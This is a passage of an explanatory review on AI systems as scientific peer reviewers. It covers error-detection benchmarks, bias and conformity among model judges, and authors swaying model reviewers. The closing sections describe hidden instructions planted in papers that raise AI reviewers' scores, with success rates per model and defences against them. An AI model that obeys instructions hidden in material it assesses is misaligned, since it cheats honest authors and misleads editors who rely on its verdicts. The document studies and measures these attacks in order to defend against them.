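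Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints.

The systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but sometimes found clear errors least often. Among the general errors in astrophysics, they found 53.5% of the subtle ones, 41.0% of the clear ones and 69.3% of the blatant ones, and machine learning showed a similar dip. The subtle general errors were typos and similar slips, which a model spots easily. A reviewer who sensibly left out typos as too minor to mention would score lower.

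### How far to trust Skepthical's lead

Skepthical had the best result in astrophysics, and its builders took some care to keep the test fair: they froze the system the day before the astrophysics papers appeared and released the errors and all the judges' decisions. But the four types of error match Skepthical's four modules. The builders also used its mathematics module to judge which complaints about mathematics were false, for every system including Skepthical. If the module makes a mistake in a review, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the complaint.

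Skepthical's lead also depends on the prompt given to the other models. Zubeldia and colleagues tried a third prompt of 471 words, which named the four kinds of error with brief examples. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields. But its rate of false complaints was much higher, at 17.1% and 21.4%, compared with 2.8% and 4.0% for Skepthical. This lower rate is probably Skepthical's main advantage, although the way the researchers checked the mathematics makes that advantage uncertain too. Skepthical costs $2.41 and takes about 24 minutes per paper, compared with an average of $0.55 and about two minutes for a single call with the long prompt.

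### When code and cited papers help

The ability to run code helped only when the prompt led the model to use it. With the long prompt, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers, and it found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical errors than a single call to the same model. With the short prompt, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the single call. On the machine learning papers, being able to run code made no significant difference, probably because those papers contain fewer numbers and equations. The median machine learning paper had 5 displayed equations, compared with 12 in astrophysics.

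Skepthical is required to check some citations against the cited papers. It picks up to ten important statements that rely on a reference and up to three more that look suspicious, downloads the cited papers where it can, and has a model judge whether each paper supports the statement that cites it. Claude Code could also download cited papers, but it never did. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%.

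In machine learning this advantage disappeared. Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, and Claude Code found 60.0% without opening a single cited paper. Part of the reason is that the errors were easier. A reader who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 without looking anything up, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated how the single calls would have done in machine learning with the same mix of errors as in astrophysics. Their detection rate would still have risen from 16.7% to 39.6%, instead of to 47.4%, so the easier mix accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The rest suggests that the models simply know the machine-learning literature better. (The sorting of the errors is itself rough, since Claude did it in one pass.)

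The researchers also traced where Skepthical's findings in astrophysics came from. The module that checks numbers with code found 27 of the 36 numerical errors in the final reviews. The mathematics module, which uses computer algebra, found only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. Models that read the whole paper found most of the others. When the citation and number modules missed an error, it was usually because they had not selected the statement for checking.

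### Three judges from three developers

Zubeldia and colleagues gave each review and the list of injected errors to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which decided by majority vote whether the review had found each error. All three agreed on 93.5% of the 4,084 decisions. When the judges were split or unsure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided again using the full paper. It rechecked about a third of the decisions this way, but this reversed only 2.7% of the total.

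One of the researchers then made the same decisions for a single astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system had written each review. The researcher agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high, but a check by one person on one paper is limited evidence.

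If a judge favours reviews by models of its own family, it will credit them with more detections than the other two judges do. For each of the eight systems that use a single family, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta = r_{\text{own}} - \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2},$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the detection rate according to the judge from the same family, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates according to the other two. In machine learning, the OpenAI judge gave GPT-5.5 with the short prompt a rate 1.9 points higher than the others did. But it was about 2.7 points more generous to all systems. After a correction for that, the difference was −0.7, which gives no sign of favouritism.

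The average corrected difference over the eight systems was −1.3 points in astrophysics and −0.05 in machine learning. Self-preference would make these numbers positive. The split votes also gave no sign of self-preference. When only one judge credited a detection, that judge came from the reviewer's own family 16.9% of the time in astrophysics and 24.3% in machine learning. If family made no difference, the share would be a third.

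This is good evidence that self-preference did not distort the detection rates. It is weaker evidence of how models would grade the quality of a review, because checking for a known error depends little on taste. The test also can't detect a preference that all three judges share.

The choice of judges can still affect a close ranking. In astrophysics, Skepthical leads GPT-5.5 with the long prompt by 9.3 points, but the lead shrinks to 2.6 points when the Google judge is excluded and ties count as misses.

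### Different models miss different errors

The best systems don't all find the same errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code with the long prompt found 91%, with almost no correlation between the errors they found. If their misses were fully independent, the two together would miss about 2% (0.20 × 0.09).

Two other studies measured the effect of pooling reviews. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran them through several models and two commercial services between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, so the gain seems to come from combining different models. Nguyen and colleagues tested papers from eight fields. The best system, an open-source program called OpenAIReview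 running GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors. The same program run with six different models found 83.3% combined.

Pooling the findings also pools the false alarms, which neither study measured. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to find its 71 errors, and someone would have to read them all. On a public website that runs OpenAIReview, users disliked 283 comments. A model classified 109 of those as false positives and 49 as trivial.

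The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. For example, in one paper he removed the details of the study's preregistration (a plan that researchers file in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A reviewer can notice a missing statement only by expecting it to be there, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page.

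### Why FLAWS gives lower scores

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores. The best model tested, GPT-5, found 39.1% of 713 errors, even though it could point to up to ten passages per paper. With one guess per paper, it found 9.0%. With up to ten guesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%.

These scores date from autumn 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The errors were also selected to be hard to find. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote one or more passages of an ICML 2025 paper to undermine a central claim. The same model then looked for the error in a fresh session, and the researchers discarded any error it found. This and other filters left only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's.

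The filter should lower a model's detection rate most on its own errors, and GPT-5 found only 30.9% of its own, compared with 44.0% of Gemini's. But the other models also had more trouble detecting GPT-5's errors, so those errors may be subtler.

FLAWS is lenient in that it gives a model credit for pointing to the right passage, even if the model misidentifies what is wrong with it. Xi and colleagues chose this because they imagine a human reviewer examining the passages that a model highlights. As with SPECS, none of these studies had people review the altered papers for comparison.

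### Errors that authors really made

Testing with real errors avoids doubt about whether injected errors are realistic, but someone has to establish what each error was. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), by Son and colleagues, introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged or that had led to a retraction. Even confirmed errors are hard to score. An author's note may mention only one of the results that an error affects, and the paper may have smaller errors that nobody listed. A model can also point to the right theorem but give an irrelevant reason.

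*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. Google's tool splits a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones. It then combines the findings and uses a web search to remove invented references and theorems. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%), and the tool found 26 (89.7%). The single call accepted a false claim about Banach spaces, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the reviewed paper's main theorem.

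The best system in the original SPOT study scored 21.1%, but that result covers the whole benchmark, which consists largely of other kinds of error, such as duplicated figures. The study also used 2025 models and a stricter grader, so the three percentages are not directly comparable as a measure of progress. Google tested its own tool and did not count false positives. Because the test included only 29 errors, the true rate for similar papers could be anywhere from roughly 74% to 96%. The errors are also public, so some of the retraction notices may have been in a 2026 model's training data or turned up in its web search, and Jayaram and colleagues mention no safeguard against this.

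Other real errors have been harder to find. Sakana AI's Multi-Layered Review missed most of the problems that had led authors to withdraw their papers. But it was writing a general review rather than searching for mathematical errors, and Xi and colleagues note that withdrawal notices are often vague about what went wrong.

Errors that nobody knew about before the test can't have leaked into the training data. Google offered authors its tool before the deadlines of two 2026 conferences, and the tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions. At ICML, 35.4% of the 733 authors who answered a survey said the tool had found an error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 11.6% of 124 respondents said the same. One author had to add seven or eight pages because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for months. Authors with something to report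 may have been more likely to answer, but they had worked on the papers and knew whether the errors were real. They also reported many mistakes by the tool, and only 64.8% at ICML and 55.8% at STOC found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

Predicting how well a system will do on ordinary papers also requires knowing how common each type of error is. Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in its astrophysics test, where a quarter were citation errors, the type it was worst at finding. If half had been citation errors, it would have found about 63%.

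In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a model-based checker on 2,500 published papers from two conferences and a journal in machine learning to estimate how many errors they contain. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics and formulas. This count includes false positives and omits errors the checker can't detect. Litvak considers correcting for missed errors by scaling up the number found, for example multiplying it by ten if reviewers find only a tenth of a given type of error. But this fails for a type that no system finds, like his deleted disclosures, because the number being multiplied is zero.

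## Can models grade reviews fairly?

The panel of models that checked whether Skepthical and its rivals caught injected errors showed no sign of favouring its members' own families, but grading a review's quality is more subjective. A judge may favour another model's writing style or misread the paper in the same way as the reviewer.

### Four faults and three remedies

A model judge can be unfair in four ways. It can favour its own output (self-preference), output from models in its family, or text by any model over text by people. It can also make the same mistakes as the other judges, for example by approving the same plausible but false criticism.

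| Fault | Removing names | Judges from other families | Averaging several judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring its own output | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Favouring its family's output | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Favouring model-written text | No | No | No |
| Making the same mistakes as other judges | No | Partly | No |

Removing names from reviews reduces a judge's bias only if the judge reacts to names, since a review's style can still reveal who wrote it. Choosing a judge from outside the writer's model family is more reliable. But different reviews will then have different judges, so someone has to correct for some judges being harsher than others.

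Averaging judges' scores reduces the effect of a preference that only one judge has, but not the effect of one they all share, as in the earlier example with three graders.

Random mistakes follow a similar rule. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The error in the average of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

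Averaging the scores of ten independent judges ($\rho = 0$) cuts the variance to a tenth of a single judge's. If the correlation between judges is 0.3, the variance falls only to 37%, and no number of judges can bring it below 30%.

A majority vote among models can be worse than a single model at rejecting invalid feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, tested whether 14 models could tell valid feedback from invalid feedback. All of them recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but they too readily agreed with invalid feedback. Suppose five judges each reject an invalid criticism 30% of the time (an invented figure), independently of one another. A majority of them would reject it only 16% of the time.

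The project also studied a "minority veto", in which a single objection is enough to reject a criticism. Under this rule, the same five judges would reject 83% of invalid criticisms, but also about 18% of valid ones if each judge accepts valid criticisms 96% of the time. Another of the project's methods uses a small set of human labels to estimate and correct each judge's bias. AICET also found that a model's general ranking did not predict how well it caught invalid feedback, which is a problem for methods such as PiCO that give the best performers the most weight as graders.

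Agreement between model judges won't reveal a fault they share. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can agree because of a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a habit of choosing the option in a certain position.

### Writers against judges

A model may rate its own writing highly because it favours its own work, because the writing appeals to every judge, or because it favours all model-written text. A table of writers against judges can separate these explanations. In the invented example below, each cell shows how often the judge chose the writing model's text over a person's text on the same subject.

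| Writer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 65% |

Judges A and B both prefer A's text to B's by 10 percentage points, so A's preference for its own text probably reflects more appealing writing rather than self-preference. The own-model premium measures self-preference as the average rate at which models choose their own text minus the average rate at which they choose the other model's text. Both averages are 72.5%, so the premium is zero. If judge B had chosen its own text 75% of the time, the premium would be 5 points.

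*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this method to data published in 2025 by Laurito and colleagues, who had five models describe products, research papers and films, and had the same models choose between each description and one written by a person.

| Subject | Chose own text | Chose other models' text | Premium, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 |
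| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The p-values come from reassigning which judge counts as "self" for each writer. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 gave a combined premium at least as large as the real one, so the data show no detectable self-preference.

The models' shared preference is much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

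The combined test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely. For films alone, the chance was only 42%, so the 5.4-point premium found there could be a real preference that the test was too weak to confirm. In the runs that recorded the order of the two texts, order decided the choice for a median of 40% of the items, about equally often whether or not a model was judging its own text.

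All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product description is very different from grading a review. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The data are public, so others can check the calculation.

### Studies that do find self-preference

Żatuchin applied the same test to a table from a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues and found a premium of 14.8 points. In that study, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of texts and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give without it, so the result can't distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text that agrees with its answer. The models also favoured passages by closely related models almost as much as their own.

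Grading reviews probably resembles this experiment more than it does the product descriptions. A review consists of opinions about a paper, and a judge from the reviewer's model family is likely to give many of the same opinions. If both wrongly report a gap in a sound proof, the judge will reward the false criticism, and rewriting the review in another style won't help.

Żatuchin also summarises about a dozen other studies, with widely varying results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own output and nine disfavoured it. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of the reported cases of self-preference pass a stricter statistical test. Another study found that strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. But Chae and colleagues found that merely labelling a text as the judge's own changed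 its score, which is a good reason to remove names.

The evidence for family preference is more consistent than the evidence for self-preference. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge grade its own output, and still found that models from the judge's family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points. A study of medical answers that used physicians for comparison found gains of 6.6 and 11.5 points within two families. Effects this large could easily decide a close ranking, so it makes sense to exclude judges that share a family with the writer, even if many models show no self-preference.

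King and Worthington did exclude them, and their test with rewritten human reviews makes it unlikely that a shared preference for certain prose explains the whole result. But GPT-5.5 could still favor the same criticisms as Claude, and only the small comparison by former editors guards against that.

### Model-written papers in a simulated conference

If models like model-written text, they may also favour model-written papers. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by simulating a conference. It used 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and 100 that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. A program running on a DeepSeek model played the reviewers, authors and area chair. On a separate set of 100 human-written papers, half of them accepted by ICLR, the program predicted ICLR's decision 73.7% of the time.

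| | Human papers | Model-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 to 10) | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted (6 or higher) | 49% | 78% |
| Won against the paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The writing program didn't run the experiments in the model-written papers because they would have taken too long. Instead, it predicted the results and analysed them as if they were real. A reviewer can't always detect this from the text, but it makes it hard to believe that these papers were better.

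To check, people compared the 15 pairs with the biggest score gaps. They preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3% of the time. These percentages would fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, a difference that could easily be chance. People clearly did not share the models' strong preference, but it is less certain that they preferred the human papers. The models were also most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so people and models may disagree less on the others.

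Li and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers, which suggests that the models share a preference. DeepSeek models also wrote the papers, so the gap in their reviews alone could have come from favoring their own family's work.

The best evidence that style matters comes from a smaller experiment, in which a model rephrased human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The gain is small, but many papers were close to the threshold of 6. The researchers also report that the model-written papers had a more varied vocabulary. However, they measured this by the share of distinct words, which tends to be higher in shorter texts, and the model-written papers were shorter.

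In later rounds, a model revised the rejected papers using the AI reviews and resubmitted them. By the third round, the simulated conference had accepted every model-written paper, but after the sixth it had still not accepted 5% of the human papers, including one that the real ICLR had accepted. Human papers with low scores were more likely to discuss risks, biases or limitations, and Li and colleagues suspect that negative statements lead the AI reviewers to give lower scores. The evidence is only a correlation, and papers with negative words in their abstracts may differ in other ways.

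### Real papers and real reviews

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same favouritism at real conferences. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written. They counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 look like favouritism:

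| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers with and without AI assistance, but the increase seemed 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. The difference was still 0.376 points after the researchers adjusted for subject area.

But these averages compare different papers, so the researchers also compared the two kinds of score within the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers fell to 0.096 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

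General leniency towards weak papers could explain most of the remaining effect. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. Where that review gave a 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. The gap almost disappeared for better papers. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in this weakest group, compared with 28% of the human ones. Multiplying this 24-percentage-point difference by 0.45, the midpoint of the gap, gives about 0.11, close to the remaining 0.096. This rough calculation suggests that AI-assisted reviews show little or no special favour to AI-assisted papers once quality is taken into account.

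The data can't rule out a small effect, because dividing the papers by quality left only 29 AI-assisted papers in the best group and 65 or 66 in each of the middle groups. A regression that compared different papers still found significant favour in the middle of the quality range, but comparing reviews of the same paper did not confirm it.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. A reviewer like that will seem most lenient toward whichever group has more weak papers. If it gives every paper 6.5, it exceeds a human score of 3 by 3.5 points and a human score of 6 by only half a point. At ICLR 2025, GPT-4o seemed 0.625 points more lenient toward AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared among accepted papers.

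The model could also be strict. When GPT-4o acted as area chair for 230 ICLR papers, using their human reviews, it accepted 19.1% of them, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. A model judge's severity therefore depends partly on its task, so a correction worked out for one task may not suit another.

At ICLR, AI-assisted papers scored lower than human papers even in AI-assisted reviews. This seems to contradict the simulated conference, where model-written papers beat human ones. Compressed scores can't explain the simulated result, because compression would only narrow the gap between two groups, not put the weaker one ahead. The papers themselves may explain the difference, since few real submissions are written entirely by a model. People also chose the scores at ICLR, and many may have used a model only to phrase opinions they already had.

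Sharma and colleagues worried that ICML's 2026 policies would help weak AI-assisted papers by giving them reviewers who also use models. In a later experiment, ICML found almost the same acceptance rate under both policies. That is reassuring about the average paper, but weak papers could still have a small advantage that doesn't show up in the average.

### What an overall grade can hide

A model judge can also be unfair to human reviews when it grades them against AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, by Fichtl and colleagues, examines this and surveys what reviewers are allowed to use models for. In May 2026, the researchers collected the rules of 63 AI and language-processing conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

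| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Use prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some use allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Most of the conferences with partial rules allow reviewers to use models for help with language, while 15 of the 18 medical journals with such rules forbid uploading the manuscript. Rules that allow only polishing leave the assessment of the paper to the reviewer, but the grading can still be unfair. If models give higher grades to model-written prose, a reviewer who has a model polish the text will get a better grade than a colleague who makes the same criticisms without that help.

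Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 review 50 papers from ICLR 2026 and 31 from *Nature Communications*. The models read the versions that the human reviewers had seen, before the authors had fixed the problems. GPT-5 was also the judge, and graded each review from 1 to 7 overall and from 1 to 5 on each of five aspects, including its use of evidence.

The table shows the results for ICLR. The last column is the difference between the average scores the reviewers gave to accepted and rejected papers, on ICLR's 1-to-10 scale.

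| Reviewer | Words | Judge's overall grade | Judge's grade for evidence | Accepted minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 2,579 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 | 1,893 | 3.5 | 2.4 | −0.03 |
| People | 454 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.53 |

Qwen3 is the clearest example of a model whose reviews were graded highly despite their weaknesses. Its reviews received a far higher overall grade than the human reviews, but it gave accepted and rejected papers almost identical scores, and its scores did not correlate significantly with the human ones. Its reviews were also slightly less specific than the human reviews by one measure. They raised only 26% of the human concerns that the researchers classed as essential, compared with 46% for GPT-5.

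The judge gave Llama 4 low marks for evidence, and on *Nature Communications* papers it graded Llama 4's reviews well below the human ones (3.0 compared with 4.6), so it did not always favour reviews written by models. GPT-5 may have favoured its own reviews, as Fichtl and colleagues acknowledge, but that would not explain its high grade for Qwen3. The length of GPT-5's reviews, which were more than seven times as long as the human ones, may also have raised their grades. They raised 52% of the other human reviewers' concerns about a paper, compared with 27% for a single human review, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns.

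The judge also gave every one of GPT-5's ICLR reviews full marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness, so these grades can't help an editor find the weaker reviews.

An overall grade also hides how the judge, whether a model or a person, weighed the separate criteria. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, compared the overall scores in ICLR 2026 reviews with the same reviewers' scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. Using a simplified model of the process, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined those criteria in the same way. In another set of reviews, GPT-4o was closer than Llama 3.1 to the way people combine criteria. A grade for each criterion would at least let an editor see whether a review earned its grade for its evidence or its tone.

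### Grading a review by its arguments

Another option is to avoid asking for an overall grade. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits each review into separate points and checks which of them human reviewers also made. The model that does the matching compares only two points at a time, so its preferences about writing style are less likely to affect the result.

Precision here is the share of the AI review's points that match a point by any human reviewer. Recall depends on the human reviewer whom the AI review matches best:

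$$\text{Recall} = \max_k \frac{\text{points by reviewer } k \text{ that the AI review also makes}}{\text{all points by reviewer } k}.$$

Suppose one human reviewer lists four weaknesses and another lists six. If the AI review makes two of the first reviewer's points and one of the second's, it matches 50% of the first list and about 17% of the second. Its recall is the higher figure, 50%, so the AI review doesn't have to agree with both reviewers when they disagree with each other.

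The framework also measures how closely the summary follows the paper, whether the review focuses on the same kinds of issues as human reviews, whether its questions are useful, and how machine-written it sounds. The summary measure is biased toward summaries that resemble the paper's text, so most models score higher than the human experts, who write shorter and more abstract summaries.

Li and colleagues tested language models on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Qwen3-8B, a small model, predicted the human scores slightly better than GPT-5.2, with an average error of 1.03 points compared with 1.14. But it found 25% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, while GPT-5.2 found 42%. Human scores cluster around 5 and 6, so a model can predict them closely without finding the same weaknesses.

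Among nine general-purpose models, those with higher recall for weaknesses tended to make smaller errors in their scores (correlation −0.781). The researchers conclude that a model must notice the same weaknesses as people to score papers as people do. They may be right, but the correlation depends heavily on two old Llama models, which had the lowest recall and by far the largest errors. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.27.

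The method also treats human reviews as the correct answers, although the scientists in the *Nature* study fully approved almost half of the AI criticisms that no person had made. The test set excludes papers on which the human reviewers disagreed strongly, so it is less clear how well the method works on controversial papers. A model also does the matching. Li and colleagues repeated it with a second model and got nearly the same numbers, but two models can make the same mistakes. A sample matched by hand would be a better check.

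### Judges who see each other's grades

So far, the judges have worked separately. If they can read each other's grades and revise their own, they may correct mistakes or all adopt the same one. In *LLM councils show groupthink*, Krishnan (2026) concludes that models do conform to one another. He took up the question after noticing that committees of people make some things better and others worse.

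In Karpathy's LLM Council, the models rank the answers before they see each other's rankings, so agreement at that stage doesn't come from social pressure. They may still agree because they have the same preferences or make the same mistake. Discussion adds social pressure, so agreement after it is weaker evidence than agreement before it.

*Conformity in Large Language Models*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, adapted psychological experiments in which people often give up a correct answer because everyone else in the group gives a wrong one. All the models tested moved towards the majority to some degree, whether or not their first answer had been correct. The models were answering questions, so the effect may differ in size when they grade reviews. In the Peer Discussion experiment, where models did act as judges, GPT-4 held its position far more often than the others, so conformity also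 depends on which models take part.

Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why it is difficult to block harmful changes of mind while allowing helpful ones. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so blocking only the harmful changes requires knowing whether the first answer was right.

Suppose a judge disagrees with the rest of its panel about 100 criticisms, and the panel is right about 60 of them. If the judge switches to the panel's view half the time, regardless of who is right, it corrects 30 mistakes and abandons 20 correct judgements that no other judge had made. The judge is now right more often, but an editor who gets only the final grades will never learn about those 20 judgements, so the first grades are worth keeping too.

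Adding a person to the discussion may not make models grade fairly. In the experiments in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions after seeing either unanimous answers attributed to friends, experts or other models, or conflicting answers from a person and a model. Human experts influenced them more than other models did. If this also holds for grading, models that see a specialist's grade may move towards it even when the specialist is wrong, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation. A journal that wants to compare human and model grades should collect both before showing either side the other's grades.

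## What sways a model reviewer besides the quality of the paper?

Model judges can favour certain prose even when nobody tries to influence them, and authors have good reason to try. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), which tests models on finance and accounting papers, warns that authors may start writing for the model's score instead of improving their research. It cites evidence that companies revised their disclosures once they knew machines read them.

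### One reviewer for every paper

An author with access to the journal's model can test a new draft every few minutes, while an author who wants to please a human reviewer has to guess who it will be and may wait months for an answer. Suppose an author has ten versions of a paper that differ only in wording, and the model's scores for them have a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an invented figure). If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Submitting that version would then gain about 0.77 points from wording alone, provided the model scores each version consistently.

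When reviewers share a model, any author can use a trick that works on it, and one flaw in the model affects every decision it informs. Model reviewers are also more predictable than people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* simulated reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The same stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

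King and Worthington's proposal includes a private prompt for this reason, and *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* likewise advises journals to keep the prompt and the model under their own control. But *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* recommends that conferences publish their prompts and model versions, so that outsiders can look for biases. A journal could perhaps meet both aims by showing the prompt only to independent auditors. Secrecy probably protects less than it seems to, though, because authors can practise on a similar model with their own prompt.

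### Hidden instructions

Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. ICLR classifies this as research misconduct, and ICML desk-rejects papers that contain such instructions. The instructions have no effect on human readers, so using models as reviewers adds a weakness that peer review didn't have before.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from three past conferences, with and without a hidden instruction. For papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, the table shows what share rose to 8 or higher with it.

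| Model | Version | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 68.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3% | 63.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the newest of the 12 models and one of the easiest to manipulate, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. Counting only scores that reach 8 makes GPT-5.4 look somewhat more resistant than it is, because a strict model's scores have further to rise. But the result is similar when any increase counts. At ICLR 2025, scores rose for 7.3% of GPT-5.4's papers and 75.6% of Gemini's. The Gemini figures for ICLR 2025 are based on only about 40 papers, because the model had already scored most of the others 8 or higher. Most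 of the 12 are also small, cheap models, and a journal would probably use a larger one.

The instruction's effect on the written criticism is less clear. About a third of GPT-5.4's reviews contained fewer negative remarks with the instruction than without it, but some would have been milder anyway because any two reviews vary.

A small average change in scores doesn't prove that a system is safe. In Teo and colleagues' test on 50 rejected papers, Multi-Layered Review had the smallest average change of the systems compared, but its changes had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, so some papers' scores changed a lot. AgentReview also seemed robust, mainly because it gives nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6.

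One defence is to avoid asking for an overall verdict. The system in *RubricReviewer* (2026) answers many narrow questions about a paper, each from specific content in the text, and builds the review from the answers. In its developers' test, a hidden instruction raised the system's average rating by 0.02 points and other systems' by 0.10 to 1.03 points. But they tried only one fixed instruction, and someone who knew the system might find a more effective one.

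*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) surveys other defences. Software can compare the page a person sees with the text the model receives, and the system can treat the manuscript only as material to assess, not as instructions. These measures block common kinds of hidden text. In one study, prompting the model to look for hidden instructions caught many of them and brought scores back towards normal, but this worked less well once the attacker could adapt. None of these defences helps when the text that sways the model is visible.

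### Rewriting a paper to please a model

Authors may use a model to improve their writing, and this rewriting can also raise the score a model reviewer gives them. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, models rewrote 60 ICLR 2026 papers for about $0.25 each, without new experiments. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored both versions. The rewritten papers gained an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale over 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer.

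Most of the edits changed only the style, but some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, which a careful reviewer should have marked down. The rewritten papers also became 6.5% more alike on a measure of text similarity. This somewhat supports the worry that AI reviewing will make science more uniform, at least in how people write it up.

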